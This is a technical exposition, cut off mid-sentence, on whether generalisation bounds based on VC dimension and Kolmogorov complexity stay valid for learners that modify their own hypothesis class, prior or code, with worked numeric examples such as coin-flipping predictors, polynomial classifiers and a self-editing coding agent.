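# Whether self-modifying learners can keep complexity and capacity generalisation bounds valid

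## What a generalisation bound promises and what self-modification changes

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from examples will do on new ones. Its main results are generalisation bounds, which guarantee, with a stated probability, that a learned predictor's error on new data exceeds its error on the data at hand by at most a computed amount. That amount grows with the freedom the learner had in choosing a predictor. Some bounds measure this freedom by the VC dimension, a number for how richly a set of predictors can label data. Others use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the chosen predictor. Both kinds hold only if certain things, above all the set of candidate predictors or the weights on them, were fixed before the data arrived. A learner that modifies itself can change these things, often while its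 scores improve.

### Risk, samples and inductive bias

In learning theory, a hypothesis is a predictor that maps inputs to outputs, such as emails to "spam" or "not spam". A learner's hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses available to it. The risk of a hypothesis $h$, written $R(h)$, is its expected error on new data from the source. When answers are either right or wrong, the risk is the probability of a mistake on the next example. Computing the risk requires knowing the source. The empirical risk $\hat R(h)$ is the average error on a sample of $n$ examples, so it can be computed from the sample alone.

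The assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) connects the two numbers. It means that every example comes from the same source and no example depends on the others. The theory assumes nothing else about the source, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory*. They regard the i.i.d. assumption as safe for handwritten digits collected from many writers. It fails badly in drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive and chemists pick by hand the few compounds they label, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample. The source also has to stay the same. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and is then used on Twitter.

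Even with perfect i.i.d. data, a finite sample does not determine which hypothesis to choose. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf imagine measurements of the force needed to drag objects of different weights, which lie almost on a straight line. A wavy curve can pass through every point exactly, and we can't tell from the sample alone whether the curve or the line has the lower risk. A physicist would still pick the line, because points rarely line up by accident. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the data equally well. It can come from a hypothesis class that contains only straight lines, or from a rule that ranks curves by simplicity.

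### One predictor, then a thousand

Take a single hypothesis that someone chose before looking at the sample. Each example then behaves like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability $R(h)$, and the empirical risk is the share of errors in $n$ tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a share falls below its expected value:

$$P\big(R(h) - \hat R(h) \ge \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

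Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ turns this into a generalisation bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 examples and $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is 0.122, so a hypothesis $h$ that errs on 34 of the 100 has a risk of at most about 46%, with 95% confidence. The confidence is about the sample, because the risk of $h$ is a fixed number. At most 5% of samples give $h$ an error rate that is below its risk by more than the margin.

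If a single hypothesis is fixed before the data are seen, no learning takes place. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that such a classifier generalises perfectly but is useless, because it fits neither the training data nor new data. Learning requires the sample to influence which hypothesis is chosen, and the inequality then no longer applies in its simple form.

Suppose that 1,000 predictors each answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a fair coin, so each has a risk of exactly 50%. On 100 examples, a typical predictor gets about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5, and the best of the thousand gets about 66 right. A learner selects this best predictor, which has an empirical risk of 34%. The bound for a single hypothesis would then put the predictor's risk at no more than 46%, but its true risk is still 50%.

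The single-hypothesis bound fails for any coin-flipper with 63 or more correct answers. One coin-flipper has only a 0.6% chance of scoring that high, but among a thousand, about six will on average, and in more than 99% of repetitions the winner scores at least 63. A bound with a nominal confidence of 95% is therefore wrong for the winner nearly every time. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. Among enough poor archers, somebody hits the bull's eye by luck and gets the place.

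The repair uses the union bound, the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Let the class contain $M$ hypotheses, and allow each of them a failure probability of $\delta/M$. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each hypothesis separately, the allowances add up to $\delta$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ in the class satisfies

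$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the thousand coin-flippers, the margin grows from 0.122 to 0.223. The upper bound on the winner's risk is now 56%, which is correct. The new bound would fail only if some coin-flipper got 73 or more right, which happens in about 0.2% of repetitions, well below the permitted 5%.

Choosing from more hypotheses increases the margin only modestly, because $M$ enters only through its logarithm. A million candidates would raise the margin to 0.29. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets $\ln M$ as the information needed to specify which member of the class the learner selected. This interpretation leads towards Kolmogorov complexity, because hypotheses need not all receive the same share of $\delta$. A prior, which is a set of weights on hypotheses that sum to at most one, can give some hypotheses larger shares and hence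 smaller margins.

### The list must come first

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality $M$ times, each time to a hypothesis that does not depend on the sample. The list of candidates must therefore be fixed in advance. Because the bound covers all $M$ hypotheses at once, the learner may then use the sample to choose among them by any rule.

The bound can fail if the learner draws up its list of predictors after seeing the data. Suppose the learner discards the 999 losing coin-flippers and then declares that its class has one member. Setting $M = 1$ in the formula gives the false figure of 46% again. The gap is wider for a learner that looks at 100 random labels and writes a single predictor to memorise them. That predictor makes no mistakes on the sample, so the formula with $M = 1$ bounds its risk at 12%, but it is wrong half the time on inputs it has not seen. The correct $M$ counts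 every predictor the learner could have ended with if the data had been different, however many it holds at the end.

The same goes for unequal weights. Seldin notes that the weights can be arbitrary and that a poor guess only loosens the bound. Changing them after seeing the sample invalidates the bound.

### Learners that change themselves

In ordinary machine learning these conditions are easy to overlook, because a human designer settles them before training starts. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) observe in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that classical theory lets a model's parameters adapt, while the designer fixes the model's form, the family of update rules and the procedure for selecting among them. A self-modifying learner may itself change its hypothesis class, its prior, the language in which it measures hypothesis length, its training procedure, or its acceptance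 rule, which is the test for whether to keep a proposed change.

In a small example from Wang and colleagues, a program sorts points between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. It starts with a low degree and adds one more power of $x$ whenever doing so raises its own measure of success. Each new class of polynomials contains the old one, so the best available fit to the sample never gets worse, and every step looks like an improvement. If nothing limits the degree, the class grows for as long as additions keep raising that measure.

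Their other case, a coding agent, is closer to current practice. This is a language model that writes and runs programs, and it edits its own prompts and tools. It may replace writing in one pass with a loop of writing, testing and repairing, store code templates for later use, add a planner, or revise its rule for choosing which edits to try. It keeps the edits that improve its results on a visible set of tests. The candidates are all the programs that the agent could come to produce. If the agent has 68 independent edits that it can switch on or off, and each combination yields one predictor, then $M$ is $2^{68}$ and the margin on 100 examples passes 0.5. If the agent can also invent new edits, there is no such value of $M$ to put into the formula.

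Many kinds of self-modification do no harm of this kind. The polynomial program may also switch between methods for fitting its coefficients, which affects which member of the class it finds but doesn't change the class. Adding features is similarly harmless if the degree is capped in advance. The program still changes its class, but every class it can reach lies within one that its designer could have specified at the start. Even a network that rewrites all its own weights need not leave its initial class. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes a network whose weights keep changing themselves while it runs, whereas most networks' weights stay fixed after training. The size of its weight matrix was still chosen beforehand, and that determined the range of matrices the network could reach. Whether a learner modifies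 itself therefore matters less than whether it can leave a family of hypotheses fixed before the data came in.

### Three things a learner can lose

Validity is the most basic property. A bound is valid if its assumptions hold and its stated probability is therefore correct. The learner that discards 999 coin-flippers and counts only the one it kept reports an invalid bound, which looks no different from a valid one.

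A valid bound can still be vacuous, meaning too loose to rule anything out. Seldin illustrates this with a learner that predicts from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are $2n$ students, the learner sees a random sample of $n$, and its class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the students. It always finds an assignment with no errors on the sample, but its expected risk is at least one quarter because it can only guess for students outside the sample. The union bound, with $M = 2^{2n}$, has a margin above 0.83, so it is valid but gives no reason to prefer the learner to a coin flip.

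Another guarantee, available before any data arrive, is that learning will succeed. A class is distribution-free PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some learner, for every accuracy $\varepsilon$ and every $\delta$, needs only a fixed number of examples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best risk in the class with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) stresses that this number must not depend on the source of the data. Finite classes meet the condition. If every empirical risk is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true risk, the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. A two-sided version of the union bound shows that all the empirical risks are this close, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once $n$ reaches $2\ln(2M/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. For a thousand candidates, $\varepsilon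 = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 2,120 examples suffice. If the class contains every possible assignment on an unlimited population, no number suffices, because for any $n$ there is a group of $2n$ students on whom the learner must guess half the time.

Decision trees show that a bound can remain valid without staying informative or guaranteeing in advance how many examples are enough. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the length of the chain. Seldin counts $2^{2^d}$ trees of depth $d$, assigns a share $1/2^{d+1}$ of the failure probability to each depth, and splits that share equally among the trees there. The shares add up to one, so the resulting bound is valid for trees of every depth at once, even for a learner that keeps deepening its trees. The bound gradually becomes less informative as the trees deepen. On 100 examples with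 $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.24 at depth 3 and 0.70 at depth 7, and from depth 9 it exceeds 1, which makes the bound vacuous. No sample size fixed in advance is enough for all depths.

A learner can still predict well after any of these losses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern networks often perform far better than worst-case bounds suggest, because of favourable biases and benign data. The losses remove the justification for expecting the learner to succeed on every data source.

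After any amount of self-modification, a learner's error can still be validly estimated by scoring its finished hypothesis once on fresh examples from the same source that played no part in producing it. Because the hypothesis was fixed independently of those examples, the bound for a single hypothesis applies however the learner arrived at it. Tested on 1,000 new questions, the winning coin-flipper would score about 50%, with a margin of 0.039. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* states, "Anything goes on the training set", and *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends this kind of bound as the standard way to report results.

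A self-modifying learner, though, usually needs to measure its error after each change rather than only once. When it changes itself in response to a score, its next version depends on the data used to compute that score. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) makes this point about competitors on machine learning leaderboards. Fresh data for every change would solve the problem, but the amount needed grows with the number of changes, and testing afterwards gives no assurance beforehand that the changes will lead to a better learner. How far, then, can a learner rewrite its own inductive bias while its bounds on complexity and capacity stay valid and informative, and what must it hold fixed, or how much data must it use, to keep them so?

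## VC dimension as a penalty on hypothesis classes

The union bound depends on $M$, the number of hypotheses in a class, which is infinite for many simple classes. For example, a spam filter might give every email a score and flag those that score at least $a$. Since $a$ can be any real number, $\ln M$ is infinite and the bound is useless. Yet on 100 emails with different scores, the filter can produce only 101 different sets of labels, because moving $a$ between two neighbouring scores changes nothing. Capacity bounds therefore use the number of ways a class can label a finite set of points instead of the number of hypotheses.

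### Shattering and VC dimension

A class shatters a set of $m$ points if it can label them in all $2^m$ possible ways. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if there is no largest one. VC stands for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who began to develop the theory in the 1960s, well before PAC learning existed, as Sutherland (2025) notes in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*.

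The spam filter has VC dimension 1. It can label a single email either way, but with two emails it can't flag the lower-scoring one and pass the higher-scoring one.

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a slightly richer example. A learner must learn what "medium build" means from records of men's weights and heights, and every candidate rule sets a lower and an upper limit on each. On a chart of weight against height, each rule is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Rectangles can shatter four men whose points on the chart form a diamond. They can't shatter any five, because a rectangle that contains the lightest, the heaviest, the shortest and the tallest also contains whoever is left. The VC dimension of this class of rectangles is therefore 4.

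A program that classifies points by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $k$ has VC dimension $k+1$. Such a polynomial can take any chosen values of $+1$ and $-1$ at $k+1$ distinct points, so the program can produce every labelling of them. It cannot produce alternating labels on $k+2$ points, because the polynomial would have to change sign $k+1$ times and it has at most $k$ roots. Each time the program adds the next power of $x$, its VC dimension therefore rises by one.

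In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters (one threshold, four limits and $k+1$ coefficients), but this is not true in general. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a class with a single parameter $\theta$ that labels a number $x$ by whether $\sin(\theta x)$ is positive. Its VC dimension is infinite. For instance, changing $\theta$ can label the points 7/32 and 11/32 in all four possible ways. The sine is positive at both points when $\theta = 2\pi$, only at 7/32 when $\theta = 4\pi$, only at 11/32 when $\theta = 8\pi$, and at neither when $\theta = 16\pi$.

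The same trick works for any number of points. We list all possible labellings of the points and choose each point so that its binary digits are its labels in that list, with 0 for positive and 1 for negative, followed by a final 1. Setting $\theta = 2^m\pi$ then gives the $m$-th labelling, because the sign of the sine depends on whether the whole part of $2^m x$ is even or odd.

The trick depends on unlimited precision. A class of $M$ hypotheses can't shatter more than $\log_2 M$ points, so if $\theta$ is stored in 64 bits, the class can shatter at most 64. If a learner can rewrite the form of its own hypotheses, limiting the number of parameters does not limit capacity unless something also limits their precision.

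### From labellings to a margin

The growth function $\Gamma(m)$ of a class is the largest number of labellings that it can produce on any $m$ points. As long as $m$ is no greater than the VC dimension $d$, this number is $2^m$. Beyond $d$ it grows only polynomially. This is the Sauer-Shelah lemma, which several mathematicians proved independently around 1970:

$$\Gamma(m) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i} \le \left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^{d} \quad\text{for } m \ge d.$$

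Polynomials of degree 5 have $d = 6$. On 100 points they can produce at most about $1.27\times10^{9}$ of the $1.27\times10^{30}$ possible labellings.

The proof shows that a class never produces more labellings of a set than it shatters subsets of that set, counting the empty subset. If the class can label a point $x$ both ways, it splits into the hypotheses that label $x$ positive and those that label it negative. The labellings of the two halves add up to the labellings of the whole class. By induction, each half has no more labellings than shattered subsets. If only one half shatters a subset, the whole class shatters it too. If both halves shatter a subset $T$, the whole class shatters both $T$ and $T \cup \{x\}$. The whole class therefore shatters at least as many subsets as the two halves combined. Since no shattered subset has more than $d$ points, the number of labellings is at most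 the number of subsets of size $d$ or less.

The count can't simply replace $M$ in the union bound, because two hypotheses that label the sample identically may differ on other points and so have different risks. The solution is to compare the sample with a second, imaginary sample of $n$ examples from the same source. If some hypothesis has a risk far above its empirical risk, it will probably also make many more errors on the imaginary sample than on the real one. Whether it does depends only on how it labels the $2n$ points together, and there are at most $\Gamma(2n)$ such labellings.

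We now pair each example in one sample with an example in the other, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members. All $2n$ examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the swaps do not change any probability. For a single labelling, a large difference in errors between the two samples would need a very lopsided run of coin tosses, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of this shrinks exponentially with $n$. The union bound over labellings multiplies that chance by $\Gamma(2n)$. If $d$ is finite, this factor grows only polynomially in $n$, so the product still tends to zero.

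The result is uniform convergence: with high probability, the empirical risks of all hypotheses in the class are close to their true risks at the same time. With the constants in Sutherland's version of the argument, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ in the class satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(en/d)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For polynomials of degree 5 and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.80 on 100 examples and 0.11 on 10,000. The logarithm of $n$ is a by-product of the proof. A more elaborate technique called chaining removes it, as Zhang (2019) mentions in *Information-theoretic lower bounds of PAC sample complexity*, and leaves a margin of the order of

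$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number of examples needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is on the order of $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. This grows linearly with the VC dimension $d$, so each further power in the polynomial requires roughly the same amount of extra data.

### Why finite VC dimension is necessary

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for distribution-free PAC learning, because uniform convergence lets a learner succeed by picking the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk. *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) shows that it is also necessary, so no learner can PAC-learn a class with infinite VC dimension.

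Suppose that a class shatters a set of $2n$ points, and that the learner receives $n$ examples. The source draws points uniformly from this set and labels them with a rule chosen at random from a collection that contains one rule in the class for each possible labelling. The learner can only guess the labels of points outside its sample, so its average risk is at least one quarter. Some rule must be at least as hard as the average. For that rule, the learner's risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although the class contains a hypothesis that makes no mistakes.

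If the VC dimension is infinite, a shattered set of size $2n$ exists for every $n$, so no sample size is enough for all sources. The hard source depends on both the sample size and the learner. Sutherland cautions that there need not be a single source on which a learner keeps failing however large the sample grows. Zhang notes that if the source is fixed before the learner is chosen, a trivial learner succeeds by always outputting the best hypothesis for that source.

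Learning takes even more examples when labels are noisy. In Zhang's construction, each of $d$ shattered points has a positive label with probability $\tfrac12 + 2\varepsilon$ or $\tfrac12 - 2\varepsilon$. To do well, the learner has to find which label is more likely for most of the points. This takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples per point, so any learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Together with a similar argument about $\delta$, this gives a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to a constant factor.

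A class of hypotheses that give yes-or-no answers is distribution-free PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls this the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. It adds that the equivalence does not hold for every kind of learning task, because some can be learned without uniform convergence.

### Degree 5 and degree 50

Suppose that the polynomial program should come within $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of the best risk in its class, with $\delta = 0.05$. Sutherland bounds the excess risk of the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk by

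$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(en/d)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This falls to 0.1 at about 17,100 examples for degree 5, where $d = 6$, and at about 104,900 examples for degree 50, where $d = 51$.

Fewer examples are enough if some polynomial in the class labels everything correctly. Blumer and colleagues show that any hypothesis in the class that fits the whole sample then has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once $n$ reaches

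$$\max\left(\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\ \frac{8d}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

This gives 3,371 examples for degree 5 and 28,652 for degree 50. The saving comes from the factor $1/\varepsilon$ in place of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

All four figures are sufficient, but the true requirement may be much lower. For degree 50, the argument about shattered sets proves only that 25 examples are too few. Zhang's lower bound has such small constants that it rules out no more than three examples. The theory gives the growth of the requirement with $d$ and $\varepsilon$ far more precisely than the requirement for any one problem.

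### Ranking hypotheses within a class

The VC margin is the same for every hypothesis in a class. The class of polynomials up to degree 50 includes straight lines, so a line chosen from this class has the same margin as the most contorted curve in it. If both make the same number of errors on the sample, the bound gives no reason to prefer the line.

A class with a low VC dimension can still contain complicated hypotheses. A class with a single member has VC dimension 0, even if that member is an enormous table of arbitrary answers. Sutherland generalises this by writing the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$ and multiplying every hypothesis in a class by the same function $f$. This flips the labels of every hypothesis at the same points, so the class still shatters the same sets and its VC dimension stays the same, however intricate $f$ is. The spam filter's thresholds can therefore be turned into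 a class of highly irregular functions with VC dimension 1. In Sutherland's view, capacity theory measures only how alike the members of a set are and contains no objective notion of a simple hypothesis.

### Structural risk minimisation

A learner needs more structure than a single class provides to prefer the line. It can arrange its hypotheses in a sequence of classes $H_1, H_2, \dots$, such as the polynomials of degree at most 1, at most 2 and so on. It then gives each class a weight $w_k$, as Seldin does for each depth of decision tree. Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, suggests $w_k = 6/(\pi^2k^2)$, so the weights sum to 1.

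Class $H_k$ receives the share $w_k\delta$ of the permitted failure probability. Let $\varepsilon_k(n,\delta)$ be the margin that holds for $H_k$ alone. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in every class satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \varepsilon_k(n,\, w_k\delta),$$

where $k$ is the first class that contains $h$. Structural risk minimisation is the rule of choosing the hypothesis for which the right-hand side is smallest. The margin now acts as a penalty that depends on the hypothesis, because a line first appears in $H_1$ and a contorted curve only much later.

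With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.119 for degree 5, including 0.006 from the weight, and 0.277 for degree 50, including 0.012 from the weight. If the best polynomial of degree 5 errs on 20% of the sample and the best of degree 50 errs on 8%, the bounds on their risks are 32% and 36%, so the rule selects degree 5. The program can stop at degree 72, because from degree 73 upwards the margin alone is larger than the 32% bound already achieved, and even a perfect fit would have a higher bound. As with the decision trees, the learner may decide how far along the sequence to go.

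The weights add little to the penalty because they enter through a logarithm under the square root. Most of the penalty comes from the VC dimension. Sutherland concludes that a learner with a reasonable number of examples loses almost nothing by not knowing the right class in advance.

Unfortunately, the choice also depends on how tight the bound is. The degree-50 polynomial in the example might well have the lower risk, and the rule rejects it only because the margin has to cover the worst possible source. Sutherland warns that a conservative bound biases the learner too strongly towards simple hypotheses, so the learner's success depends on how good its designers are at theory. In practice, people more often try several classes and compare the results on separate validation data.

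Regularisation applies this idea in everyday practice by adding a penalty for large coefficients to the training error. Sutherland derives a version of it from structural risk minimisation. The classes contain linear predictors whose coefficient vectors have length at most $r$, $2r$, $4r$ and so on, and the margin is roughly proportional to the length of the vector divided by $\sqrt n$. The scale $r$, like the weights, must be set before the data arrive.

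### Learning with a sample size that depends on the target

The class of polynomials of every degree shatters arbitrarily large sets, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not PAC learnable. *Nonuniform Learnability* (2018) points out that the class is still non-uniformly learnable, which is a weaker condition. This means that some learner, for every $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and hypothesis $h$ in the class, needs only a finite number of examples to reach a risk of at most $R(h)+\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the source of the data. That number may depend on $h$, whereas PAC learning requires a single number that works for every $h$.

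Structural risk minimisation achieves this for any countable sequence of classes with finite VC dimensions. The learner chooses the hypothesis with the smallest risk bound, so its risk is at most the bound for the target $h$. Because the target is fixed, its empirical risk is close to its true risk by Hoeffding's inequality. To come within 0.1 of the best polynomial of degree 5 with 95% confidence, the learner needs about 18,800 examples, about 10% more than the 17,100 it would need if it knew the degree. For degree 50, it needs about 112,900 examples instead of 104,900, or about 8% more.

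Blumer and colleagues treat convex polygons similarly. The class of all convex polygons has infinite VC dimension, but it is learnable if the sample size may grow with the number of edges of the polygon to be learned.

The learner no longer knows in advance how much data will be enough, because it doesn't know the degree of the best polynomial or the number of edges. It can still compute a valid bound on the risk of its own hypothesis from its sample, but it can't tell whether some polynomial of much higher degree would do far better.

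Sutherland proves that any non-uniformly learnable class of yes-or-no hypotheses is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. The proof groups the hypotheses by the number of examples the learner needs to compete with them at $\varepsilon = 1/8$ and $\delta = 1/7$. If one of these groups had infinite VC dimension, the argument about shattered sets would produce a source on which the learner failed.

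The class of all labellings of an infinite population is not a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. If it were, we could choose a separate group of individuals for each class in the union, with each group too large for its class to shatter. Each group would then have a labelling that its class can't produce. A labelling of the whole population that combines these would belong to none of the classes, contradicting the assumption that their union contains every labelling. So no choice of weights could make this class learnable, even non-uniformly.

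### Conditions for a valid capacity bound

The step that swaps examples between the real and the imaginary sample requires i.i.d. data. If the source changes over time, or if earlier predictions influence later examples, the two samples are no longer interchangeable. For examples that arrive in an arbitrary or adversarial order, the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, replaces VC dimension.

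The loss must also be bounded. A yes-or-no error meets this condition because it counts as 0 or 1. For losses that range from $a$ to $b$, the confidence term in Sutherland's bounds includes a factor of $b-a$. If the loss had no upper limit, a rare but very large error could dominate the risk without appearing in the sample.

Measurability is a more technical requirement. The proof uses the probability that at least one hypothesis in the class has a misleading empirical risk, and this probability is undefined for some uncountable classes. Blumer and colleagues assume that every concept is a Borel set, which covers any region built from rectangles by countably many operations, and they impose further conditions on the class where needed. A self-modifying program is unlikely to violate the measurability requirement, because the programs it could write form a countable set.

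The class, or the sequence with its weights, must be fixed before the sample is drawn. If the learner chose its class after seeing the data, swapping two examples would also change the class, and a count of labellings for one class would no longer cover all the outcomes. The bound can then be far too low even when the VC dimension is tiny. Suppose a learner receives 10,000 different inputs with labels from coin tosses. It writes a function $f$ that memorises all the labels, multiplies every threshold rule by $f$, and uses the products as its hypothesis class. This class has VC dimension 1, and one of its members makes no mistakes on the sample. The formula bounds that member's risk at 6%, but the member is wrong half the time on new inputs. A valid bound would have to use the class of all products the learner could have formed, whatever the labels, and that class shatters the whole sample.

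## Kolmogorov complexity as a prior over hypotheses

A function that memorises 10,000 coin tosses can belong to a class of VC dimension 1, but it almost certainly has no short program. Penalising description length therefore discourages memorisation that penalising capacity may not. The description-length penalty applies to each hypothesis separately, and the candidates can include every program a computer could run.

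### Programs and prefix codes

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(h)$ of a hypothesis $h$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $h$, in a programming language fixed beforehand. A rule that flags every email containing the word "lottery" has a short program, while the shortest program for a table of arbitrary answers is usually about as long as the table itself.

We can turn lengths into a prior by giving each hypothesis $h$ the weight $2^{-K(h)}$, which halves with every extra bit. A prior's weights must sum to at most one. If every string of bits were a program, the $2^k$ strings of length $k$ would contribute a total weight of 1 for each $k$, so the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

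A prefix code solves this problem. It is a set of codewords in which none is the beginning of another, such as 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. The Kraft inequality states that the codeword lengths $L(h)$ of any prefix code satisfy

$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1.$$

The proof uses an endless sequence of fair coin tosses, written as bits. The sequence begins with a particular codeword of length $L$ with probability $2^{-L}$. It can't begin with two different codewords, because the shorter one would then be the beginning of the longer one, which a prefix-free code doesn't allow. The events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to at most 1.

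Any programming language becomes a prefix code if each program starts with its own length. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the extra length as $2\log_2 K(h)$ bits, or about 20 bits for a 1,000-bit program. From here on, $K(h)$ includes these extra bits, so $2^{-K(h)}$ is a prior.

### The Occam bound

The rest of the derivation is a union bound with unequal shares. Hypothesis $h$ receives the share $2^{-L(h)}\delta$ of the permitted failure probability, and by the Kraft inequality the shares add up to at most $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives each hypothesis its own margin. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis that has a codeword satisfies

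$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the Occam bound, named after Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer simpler explanations. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.06 for a hypothesis of 100 bits, 0.19 for 1,000 bits and 0.59 for 10,000 bits. The bound becomes vacuous at about 28,850 bits, or 2.9 bits per example.

The bound holds for the memorised coin tosses. Each program labels the 10,000 inputs in one way, and fewer than $2^{9{,}991}$ programs have at most 9,990 bits. The coin can produce $2^{10{,}000}$ labellings, so the chance that any of these programs matches the tosses is below 1 in 500. A program that memorises the tosses therefore almost certainly has more than 9,990 bits, which gives it a margin of at least 0.589, above its true risk of 50%.

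The margin shrinks if a hypothesis makes no errors on the sample. A hypothesis with a risk above $\varepsilon$ fits all $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The same weighted union bound then limits the risk of every error-free hypothesis to

$$\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

In *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022) study a learner that always picks the shortest program consistent with the sample. If some program of 1,000 bits labels everything correctly, the learner's choice is at most 1,000 bits long. With 95% confidence, its risk is then at most about 10% after 7,000 examples and 7% after 10,000. The learner doesn't need to know the length of the correct program. Pinon and colleagues ignore the computing time needed to find the shortest program, which can be enormous.

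### An upper bound on K is enough

No program can compute $K$ for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, a contradiction. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) recounts that Ray Solomonoff, who based a general theory of prediction on program length in 1964, already suggested counting only programs that finish within a time limit. We can compute this version by trying all short programs, but nobody knows whether a fast method exists.

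The Occam bound holds for the codeword lengths of any prefix code, so a learner does not have to find the shortest program. It can use an ordinary compressor, as long as the decompressor was fixed before the data arrived. The compressed length plus the length of the decompressor is an upper bound on $K(h)$. If the compressor misses a pattern, the learner reports a larger margin than necessary, but the bound remains valid.

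A learner that modifies itself can encode its current version as a list of changes to its original program. If it chooses each change from a fixed menu of 64, a change takes 6 bits, plus one bit to indicate whether another follows. After 100 changes the code has about 700 bits, and the margin on 10,000 examples is 0.16. The margin doesn't depend on how the learner chose the changes or how often it looked at the sample while choosing.

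Code length also covers the coding agent that invents its own edits, for which there was no finite number of candidates $M$. The agent writes out each new edit in the original language, and the edit's length loosens the bound. The bound stays valid however many edits the agent invents, provided that the original program and the language don't depend on the sample, but long edits can make it vacuous.

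### Code length and VC dimension

Fewer than $2^{k+1}$ programs have length at most $k$ bits. A class of $M$ hypotheses can't shatter more than $\log_2 M$ points, so limiting hypotheses to those with programs of at most $k$ bits also limits the capacity of the class, to a VC dimension of at most $k$.

For such a class, though, the code length gives a much tighter bound than the VC dimension. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 examples, the capacity bound with Sutherland's constants gives a margin of 0.82, whereas the Occam bound gives 0.19 for a program of 1,000 bits. Both margins grow roughly as the square root of the number of bits, but the capacity bound has larger constants and an extra logarithm.

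The converse fails, because a class with small VC dimension can contain hypotheses of unlimited description length. A spam filter that flags every email scoring at least $a$ belongs to a class of VC dimension 1. If $a$ is a real number drawn at random, its binary digits almost certainly follow no pattern, so no finite program computes the filter exactly. On 10,000 examples, the capacity margin is 0.06 for every threshold. The Occam margin is about 0.03 for a threshold written with 30 binary digits and 0.19 for one written with 1,000, although the two filters may agree on nearly every email.

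*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* suggests why description length and capacity often increase together in practice. There are more long descriptions than short ones, so a class that contains every hypothesis describable within a given length tends to gain capacity as that length increases.

A learner can also combine the two penalties. It describes a whole class with a program of $L$ bits, gives the class the weight $2^{-L}$, and applies the capacity bound within it. This is structural risk minimisation over all classes in some describable collection. If a class has VC dimension $d$, the margin for its members is

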